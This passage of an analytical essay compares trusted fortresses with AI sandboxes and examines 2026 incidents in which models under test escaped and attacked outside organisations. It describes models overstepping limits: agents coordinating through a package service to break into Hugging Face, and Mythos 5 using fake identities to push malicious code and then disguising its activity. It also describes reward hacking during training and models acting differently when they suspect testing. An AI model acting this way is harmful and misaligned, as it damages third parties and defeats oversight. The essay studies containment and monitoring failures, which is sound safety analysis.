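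But in the same research by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults, however reliable the automation was. The lapses came when people had other tasks to do as well. For this reason, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the word "complacency". A busy operator should look less often at a gauge that rarely needs attention, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. A researcher must work out how often an ideal operator would have looked before calling this complacent. The fort with one patrol raised the same difficulty, because it should watch its strong side less often without neglecting it completely.

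The experiments support a narrow version of the thesis. People with several things to do tend to stop checking a safeguard that performs steadily, and sometimes check it less than they should. That is a reason to test a trusted barrier on a fixed schedule rather than only when someone feels worried. However, students in a simulator are in a very different situation from soldiers on a wall, and none of these studies measures how often a real defence fails because people check it too little.

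### Judging defenders after the fall

Anyone who applies the test for complacency to a captured fortress already knows that the fortress fell, and that knowledge distorts their judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in experiments published in 1975. He gave people a short description of an episode such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. He did not tell one group how the war ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so most of them received false information.

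People who had heard nothing about the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who believed that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. Belief in a Gurkha victory raised its estimated probability from about 21 to 38 per cent, and belief in either kind of stalemate had a similar effect. Beliefs about the ending also changed which details of the description people considered important. In a further experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but their estimates were still too high.

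The vultures at Sardis are a detail of this kind. They look like an obvious warning because Lagoras climbed the wall where they sat. In the year before, an officer who demanded extra sentries because of birds on a cliff above a heap of dead mules might have seemed foolish. Similarly, the blocked well at Jefer stands out in the story of Aqaba because the Arabs reopened it, whereas nobody tells stories about the demolished wells that stayed closed.

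Allowing for hindsight does not excuse the defenders of Sardis, because posting a sentry on a city wall during a siege is an ordinary precaution that needs no special foresight. It weakens the charge of complacency most where the alleged mistake was a failure to predict something, such as how much effort Rome would put into taking Masada. If a historian would have praised the empty stretch of wall as a sensible saving of manpower had the place held, the charge rests on the outcome.

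### Strong places that held

Captures of strong places are famous because they surprised people, so a list of famous captures is weak evidence of how often strong places fall. In 1565 a large Ottoman army landed on Malta, which the Knights of St John held with a few thousand men. The army took about a month to capture one small fort, St Elmo, then failed against the main positions and left in September when help arrived from Sicily. Spanish and French forces besieged the British in Gibraltar from 1779 to 1783 but never took it. Their greatest effort, in September 1782, relied on floating batteries whose thick, wetted timbers they trusted to resist fire, but the garrison burned the batteries with red-hot shot.

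Constantinople has the longest record. Its land walls dated from the fifth century, and the city survived the Avars in 626, an Arab fleet and army in 717–718, and many other attacks. Enemies captured it three times in about a thousand years. In 1204 Crusaders broke in from the harbour side, where the walls were weaker. In 1261 a small Greek force got in by night while most of the garrison was away on a raid. The Ottomans took the city in 1453 with heavy guns and an army many times larger than the defence. Only the capture of 1261 looks much like Sardis, and even then the garrison may have left more because it thought no enemy was near than because it trusted the walls.

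The strongest evidence for a defence may be that nobody attacked it, but an attack that never happens leaves almost no trace. Germany drew up plans to invade Switzerland in 1940 and never carried them out. The Swiss had prepared to fight from fortifications in the Alps, but an unoccupied Switzerland was also useful to Germany, and historians disagree about how much the fortifications mattered. Such cases are hard to classify, but leaving them out makes strong defences look worse than they are.

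Suppose that of 100 places with a reputation for great strength, 70 are never attacked, 24 are attacked and hold, and 6 fall. The chance that such a place falls is 6 per cent, or 20 per cent (6 in 30) if it is attacked. If later generations remember only the six that fell, the chance will seem to be 100 per cent. The five-step argument about AI effectively uses this last figure.

Even a complete list of captures would not show that complacency caused them. Suppose five of the six fallen places had left a stretch of wall unguarded. How strongly this pointed to complacency would depend on how many of the 24 places that held had done the same.

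| Of the 24 places that held | Fell, with a stretch unguarded | Fell, with every stretch guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 had left a stretch unguarded | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 20 had left a stretch unguarded | 5 of 25 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Neglect is associated with a tenfold increase in risk in the first row and no difference in the second, but the places that fell look the same in both.

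Counts of real sieges cannot show whether strong cities fell more easily than weak ones, as Lagoras believed, or even whether most strong cities that were attacked fell. The attackers won 73 per cent of the 26 sieges that Polybius describes in detail, and Teytelbaum cites a modern estimate that Philip V succeeded in 70 per cent of his. But Philip chose which cities to attack, and Polybius selected the sieges he described in detail, mentioning another 61 only briefly. If the attackers had lost all 61, their success rate across the 87 sieges would be 22 per cent, and if they had won them all, it would be 92 per cent. Neither count separates strong places from weak ones, records which garrisons were careless, or includes the cities that nobody attacked.

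History can support the first two of the three possible conclusions about AI containment. Sardis shows that a trusted defence can fall because people trusted it, and the automation experiments show people today neglecting checks in a similar way. Together they justify asking what someone who doubted a trusted layer would add to it, and adding it when the effort is small compared with the loss it might prevent. A sentry on the Saw would have been worth posting even if the chance of an attack there had been one in a hundred. The third conclusion, that a trusted layer will probably fail, needs a failure rate, which would have to come from the record of AI containment itself.

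## AI sandboxes that were trusted and failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached the open internet from environments that should have been sealed, and had broken into other organisations' computers. The evidence about the defenders is much better than for any ancient siege, because computers logged events to the minute and both companies published accounts of what their staff noticed and decided. But the companies wrote these accounts about themselves after the failures, so what staff did beforehand is better evidence of what they believed than how the companies later described their sandboxes.

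### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. With the filters off, almost nothing except the sandbox and the network rules around it prevented these models from reaching other people's computers.

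In its first statement, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", and in August it added that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Neither statement describes the tests, and outsiders have not seen an assessment of the sandbox, so they can't tell how long the tests lasted or what kind of attacker they simulated.

The design is better evidence of what the engineers thought. According to OpenAI's technical report, they wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and visits to prohibited destinations, and to keep a model's network activity visible. Giving the sandboxes access to the package service was safe only if no model could make the service do anything except fetch packages, and that assumption turned out to be wrong.

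The engineers also assumed that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated this at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, as they understand it, the package service was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

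OpenAI's log and its two August accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file of their own to the package service for the first known time | No recorded response |
| 12 May | Began leaving one another notes there | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time an internal team saw the notes and some disallowed internet access |
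| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | Failed in three early attempts to reach outside addresses | OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online and resumed the evaluations |
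| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder |
| 16–17 July | Continued to work inside OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A second security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and find the link |

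People inside OpenAI saw disallowed internet access in May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff who answered an alert in June traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the June alert, which seems fair, although the May sightings came first.

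OpenAI responded on 5 July by revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the flaw it had found, limiting what agents could ask of the service and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. But the sandboxes could still reach the service, and the service could still reach the internet, which was what had made the flaw dangerous. The agents found another flaw and escaped again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

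Hugging Face was the first to discover that something had gone wrong outside OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. The company did not know whose system it was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

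The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Whoever asked evidently didn't suspect the company's own tests, which is the clearest sign of what people at OpenAI believed in mid-July. The alert on 19 July concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

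### Whether OpenAI was complacent

Someone who doubted the sandbox would most likely have added monitoring. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, and flag signs of misconduct. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The company admits that they did not cover the evaluations in which the incident happened.

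OpenAI turned off the filters because it wanted an undistorted measurement, and a filter that blocks an attack changes the result. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, which can raise an alarm without interfering. Someone who doubted the sandbox would almost certainly have used them. OpenAI did so once it had reason to doubt, and it now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The omission meets the test for complacency, though cost may have been part of the reason, since monitoring takes a lot of computing power and OpenAI says it is now spending significantly more on it.

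OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had in early July may have been less capable, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at recognising such behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after the alert of 27 June.

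The advice not to stop that run is harder to classify. OpenAI hasn't given the reasons for it. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, and the on-call staff may have thought that the test explained the alert. They may have relied on the sandbox to contain whatever happened in the test, or they may have taken the activity for normal test traffic without thinking about the sandbox at all. Stopping the run would have done little harm, so somebody who doubted the sandbox would probably have stopped it. But that might not have saved Hugging Face. It would probably have brought forward the repairs of 5 and 6 July by about a week, and those repairs failed within two days.

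The decision to resume on 7 July looks worse. OpenAI had just seen agents under test gain administrator-level control of the service. Someone who doubted that the service was secure would have disconnected it from the internet, or at least had someone watch it closely. OpenAI removed it from the research environment altogether after 20 July, so cutting it off was possible, though the company acknowledges that its stricter controls slowed research. But the people who approved the restart apparently didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May, so they may have acted out of ignorance rather than trust.

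OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues investigated separately, without payment from OpenAI, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the agents' conduct in May or OpenAI's response, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### Anthropic and Irregular

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search the records of its own security tests for the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six of 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into the real systems of an outside organisation. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations.

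A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet without either company knowing, so these models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. It had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This is unusually good evidence of what the designers believed, because the instructions were written before anything had gone wrong. Instructions for such tests do contain fiction, including invented companies to attack, but Anthropic confirms that it did not know this part was false.

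In four of the runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company, and the models obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of that company's data. In another run, a model published harmful software in a public registry, and fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security checks removed it. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

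The first warnings were in the records of the runs, where the models' written reasoning sometimes identified the systems as real. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular acted on them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. He saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. He also asked whether anyone had collected the environments' network logs and whose job it was to read them, and complained that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about unusual activity.

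Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now say that there were only three incidents. There had been a fourth, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it went unnoticed for about seven months. In a September assessment, Anthropic explained that its first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found those runs, including the January incident, in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned 481 million records of its models' work, checked 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

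The well at Jefer is a closer parallel to the failure at Irregular than Aqaba's trenches or the cliffs of Masada. The Ottoman garrison at Maan seems to have wrongly believed that the well had been destroyed. In both cases, people relied on a closure that had never been complete, and an inspection would have shown this. The AI companies had less excuse for not checking, because the garrison would have had to send men into hostile desert, whereas a programmer needs only minutes to write a check that tries to open an outside web page from a test machine.

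The argument from strongholds concerns strong barriers that people trusted too much. But at Irregular the barrier was missing where people relied on it, so these incidents do not show how well a properly sealed sandbox would have held.

Anthropic's case, though, shows complacency more clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic lists three precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the runs live, and reading the records or network logs more thoroughly. The first would have taken little effort, and anyone who doubted the isolation would have started with it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, namely that somebody had set up the test environment correctly. However, the companies may have trusted each other more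 than they trusted the sandbox. If Anthropic thought Irregular had checked the connection, and Irregular thought Anthropic didn't need it closed, the check could have been missed even if neither had much confidence in the sandbox.

Anthropic also took security seriously in general. In early April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By its own account, however, this effort missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. Its models attacked other people's systems while much of the company was worrying about attacks on its own. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records.

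### A model told to escape

Another case from April is different because Anthropic had told the model under test, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to escape. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that the model emailed Sam Bowman, who leads work on model safety at Anthropic, to tell him that it was on the internet.

The test measured the model's ability to escape when told to, and gave no evidence of how likely it was to try without being told. It also does not show that the designers trusted the sandbox too much, since they set a capable attacker on it, as someone who doubted it would. If the email was the first anyone knew of the escape, the monitoring around the sandbox was poor, but such tests are meant to find weaknesses.

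From early April, Anthropic knew that one of its models could get out of at least one sandbox. The company says that since developing Mythos Preview it has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. But it apparently did not change how it treated barriers provided by others, and it continued to rely on a single setting in a partner's environment.

The same article mentions that in March developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was then trying to mine cryptocurrency. Staff who ran hacking tests at OpenAI in June had probably heard of at least one of these episodes, though the company's account doesn't confirm it. The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Claude Mythos 5 doesn't help answer this question, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access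 and no barrier failed.

### What the companies changed, and a second escape

OpenAI now designs its research environment on the assumption that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine. It requires code from high-risk models to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions at the sandbox and at the wider computer cluster. It has also added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

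Anthropic built a program that monitors tests and blocks a model's action if the model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It moved its high-risk security tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asked its partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. Both companies adopted new rules for stopping a run and began testing the barriers more often.

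Perhaps the most telling change is that Anthropic now asks for instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim that there is no access. Whenever a setting was wrong, that claim gave the models a false description of their environment, whereas an instruction remains clear even if the barrier is missing.

On 26 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure sandbox again the previous weekend. The upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, and it stopped training once more.

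The second escape suggests that complacency wasn't the only problem. By September OpenAI had publicly called the July attack a "warning shot", rebuilt much of its research environment and delayed its most important work. Agents got out even though OpenAI had every reason to doubt its sandboxes. It announced this escape within about a week, whereas 55 days had passed between the first disallowed internet access in May and the day it linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face. Two incidents can't establish much, but they fit the idea that doubt does more to help a company notice failures quickly than to prevent them.

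### Ordinary errors or misplaced trust

OpenAI described its incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Anthropic at first called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September it withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed and judged their conduct more harshly, but it still thinks that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's package service had unknown vulnerabilities, and Irregular's environments had a wrong setting. On this view, these are ordinary problems that also affect companies outside AI, and no theory about overconfidence is needed to explain them.

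This is a good explanation of how the models got out, but it doesn't explain well why it took weeks or months for anyone to understand what had happened. Trust explains the delay better. Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The companies removed the safeguards because they expected the isolation to hold, but then did not check carefully enough whether it was holding. Both had monitoring systems but used them mostly for other work. Since the two companies left the same gap separately, they probably had a similar reason.

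That reason may have reflected sensible priorities. Systems that hold customers' data or a company's own code contain things worth stealing. A test range contains invented companies, and Anthropic observes that it can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. But invented targets protect outsiders only as long as the model stays among them, so this reasoning also depends on the isolation.

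A defender with limited means should also watch the safer side less, as in the example of the fort with one patrol. Both companies did some monitoring of their evaluations, though it may not have been enough. The alert of 27 June came from a security tool that was working properly, and Anthropic reviewed samples. In these tests, a model skilled at breaking into computers was instructed to do so with its filters off. OpenAI monitored this less closely than a coding assistant, and it is hard to see why it deserved less attention.

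Poor communication is an alternative to both explanations, and a strong one for some of OpenAI's decisions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, and OpenAI itself lists weak escalation of early signs among the causes. The team that saw the disallowed access in May may have been very alarmed. If its concerns never reached the people who restarted the tests on 7 July, trust alone can't explain their decision.

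Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, had failed as much as security had. The security failures still mattered, since a model inclined to cheat can escape only if the sandbox has a flaw.

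The most likely account combines these explanations. Ordinary faults made the failures possible, and trust in the sandboxes' isolation is the best available reason why the most dangerous tests had some of the weakest monitoring. A failure to pass on information explains the decisions of 27 June and 7 July at least as much as trust does. The link between trust and weak monitoring is an inference from where the monitors were. Neither company's account cites anything written before July in which someone argues that a secure sandbox made monitoring unnecessary.

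### Containment that held

Sandbox failures get counted, but companies don't announce that a week of testing ended with every model still contained. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents misbehaved, for example by going against what a user wanted, escaping from a test or inventing results. Only some of these cases were escapes, and the total comes without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

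Anthropic has reported a partial exception. After the July incidents, it searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case in which a model running in the company's own sandbox software broke through to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. Models had used several incorrect settings, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This is some evidence that a sandbox can hold against very capable models. The evidence would be stronger with the number of runs and the number of models that tried to get out.

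The incidents in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs all took place in environments from one partner, where the same kind of mistake had left the internet open. They are closer to one failure with several consequences than to independent trials of a barrier, so they don't show that a sandbox fails about once in 23,500 attempts. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not independent either, since they shared discoveries and relied on the same package service.

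Undetected failures, by contrast, make containment look more reliable than it was. Until August, the January incident would have counted as a test in which containment held, and Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. Calculating a usable failure rate would require the number of separately configured environments, the number of real attempts to leave them, and a search thorough enough to find unnoticed escapes. Anthropic's scan of 481 million records comes closest to such a search, but it covered many kinds of work besides security tests, and most of those records probably come from models that had no reason to try to leave.

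## An attacker whose conduct its defenders trained

Unlike a fortress, which keeps an enemy out, a sandbox holds something its owners made. Masada's defenders could not make Silva's soldiers less willing to attack, but a developer chooses the tasks a model trains on, decides what earns a reward and writes the instructions for each test. These choices affect both how often the model tries to attack (its propensity) and how likely an attempt is to succeed (its ability).

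Being inside also gives the attacker a better starting position, which slightly strengthens the warning. The Arabs had to cross the desert to reach Aqaba's supply road, but a model under test starts on the equivalent of that road, because its owners must give it a working computer and software packages before it can do anything useful.

If a model tries to escape its sandbox in a fraction $a$ of its runs, and each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of a breach in one run is $a \times s$. Suppose it tries in one run out of ten, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The chance of at least one breach in a thousand runs is then about 10 per cent. If better training makes attempts a hundred times rarer, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent with no change to the sandbox. But training can also raise $a$, and it may raise $s$ at the same time, because a model that has practised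 getting round obstacles will probably be better at it.

### What the training rewarded

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used automated monitors to review the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the research model mainly responsible. Agents probed beyond their permitted bounds more often as training went on. They searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Some of this probing earned rewards, which would have made it more frequent.

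One task asked an agent to recreate a hidden software library by sending it inputs and comparing its outputs with those of the agent's own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that held the library, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. Another task required a social media post to show a particular update time, but the agent had not been given a way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full control of the machine, gave itself the same control and changed the time. The task had no working solution of the intended kind and the reward depended on the result, though nobody had set out to teach the agent to take over computers.

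Impossible tasks were behind much of the trouble in July too. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because agents that did more reasoning also joined the message board more often, and hard tasks lead to more reasoning.

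Most of these agents already had the right answer. Each task hides a piece of data, the flag, and the agents could use public code online to work out how to get it. But some had also read that the grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

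OpenAI's review can't prove that the rewards led to the attack, and the company says only that they may have contributed. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did.

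This part of the reversal makes the warning considerably stronger, because developers can create an attacker by accident when they train a model on faulty exercises. Such faults are common. When Anthropic froze its training environments for review in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking.

### What instructions changed

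After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym would attack infrastructure outside its assigned task. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before its task). In its technical report, OpenAI describes a similar fall in preliminary experiments with Codex, its coding product.

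No besieged commander could make an assault a hundred times less likely by rewording a message, so the warning from sieges applies less strongly to AI systems. But the drop in attacks came from the harness and the prompt, without any new training. The same model can be far safer under one set of instructions than another, so its good record in a product is poor evidence of how it will behave in a bare test environment.

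OpenAI does not give the rates themselves. If half of the runs had originally included such an attack, one in 200 still would, which is four or five in a single pass through the 898 tasks. Even so, a rule against attacking outsiders is a precaution with unusually few drawbacks because, unlike the filters that OpenAI had switched off, it leaves the model free to attack its assigned target as hard as it can.

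### Whether the attacker was determined

The argument from strongholds requires a determined attacker, and the models were persistent. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful package within its first 70 actions and succeeded after about 1,400. In between, it tried to open email accounts, find a phone number and obtain money to pay for one.

The model was trying throughout to capture the flag, and the internet was only a means of doing so. Anthropic found no sign in any of its four incidents that a model had goals beyond the assigned exercise. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended.

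Some models would have given up if they could. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that the task had become impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's machine.

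Anthropic's internal research model, which had also lost its target, behaved similarly in an experiment. Investigators replayed its run from the point where the target disappeared, but changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty. It did so within four turns every time. Silva would probably not have abandoned the siege of Masada just because he was allowed to fail.

The warning is weaker where the attacker is determined because it has no way out, since developers can provide one and can check beforehand that each task has a solution. But a model without a way out can do as much damage as a hostile one, and scruples do not reliably stop it. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a task. Some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, including one that called it "clearly unethical", but hundreds of others took part.

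### Signs of a real target

In July Anthropic compared how three models had reacted to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The internal research model, the newest, recognised that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic saw a possible trend towards better behaviour in more advanced models, but cautioned that the comparison was not controlled. The models had different tasks and targets, and two of them had only one run each.

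By September, investigators had replayed the runs from chosen points, often after editing the evidence shown to the model. They could observe what each model wrote and did, which may differ from what it believed.

| Model | What it usually wrote about its target | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A clear statement that it had no permission |
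| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | An outright statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | A simulation, until it recognised a real company | Words placed in its own reasoning to say that the target was real |

The research model's decision to stop was mostly luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. Earlier in the run, the model had tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 66 per cent of the pieces to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original run.

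For Mythos 5 the corresponding figures were 79 per cent and 1 per cent. Inserting stronger signs of a real system just before it committed to the harmful package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. When its data included a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, it always abandoned the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

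Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the company was real. Its rate of contact with the target was 67 per cent when a record showed that the company had existed for years, and 69 per cent without that record. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

Developers can therefore prevent some attacks by stating limits plainly, but this may not work for long. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 per cent when three of the model's turns had followed it. An instruction given at the start of a run of 1,800 actions may have little effect by the end.

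These findings also strengthen the warning, because a model cannot be relied on to notice that a barrier is missing. Training may be part of the cause, since many training environments are simulations and a model that concludes during training that it is in one is usually right. Anthropic suspects that models lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

### An incident without a barrier to break

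On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Seven models made 122 attempts at challenges on simulated networks. In ten of these attempts, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

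Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs. It made 43 attempts in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth run was one of 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but the institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

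Impossible tasks explain only part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders. Checking that tasks can be solved would help but would not remove the problem.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar faults, though less markedly. AISI (2026), in its summary of the work, adds that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less.

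That last result is less encouraging than Anthropic's finding that an outright statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The two don't strictly conflict, because the scenarios and the wording differed. Together they suggest that plainly stating the facts sometimes stops a model, but not always.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but wrote more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being watched, the replays make it look safer than it is. Suspecting a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's own simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly,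 that their surroundings were fake, so they might have behaved better in a real setting.

### How far good conduct carries over

Mythos 5 provides some of the best evidence that training can reduce these faults. Anthropic trained two versions of it. The first practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second skipped these tasks and also lost rewards for asking unnecessary questions. The second version's alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

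Anthropic now calls leaving those exercises out a mistake. It has since taken a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the copy averaged 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same midpoint, averaged 4.1. The test used only a dozen scenarios, but because both models started from the same point, this is a much better comparison than the one between the three models in July.

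The improvement in later models has been uneven. In a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent, and the older Opus 4.6 in 21 per cent. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without leaving its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 never tried. A developer who had seen only the programming results might have concluded that Mythos 5.1 respected its limits everywhere.

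Evidence on how alignment training generalises is similarly mixed. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that older Claude models almost stopped misbehaving on a test of fictional dilemmas after they were trained to advise people about ethical problems. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's principles for its models also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. But training on cases that closely resembled the test raised test scores without improving the results of separate audits.

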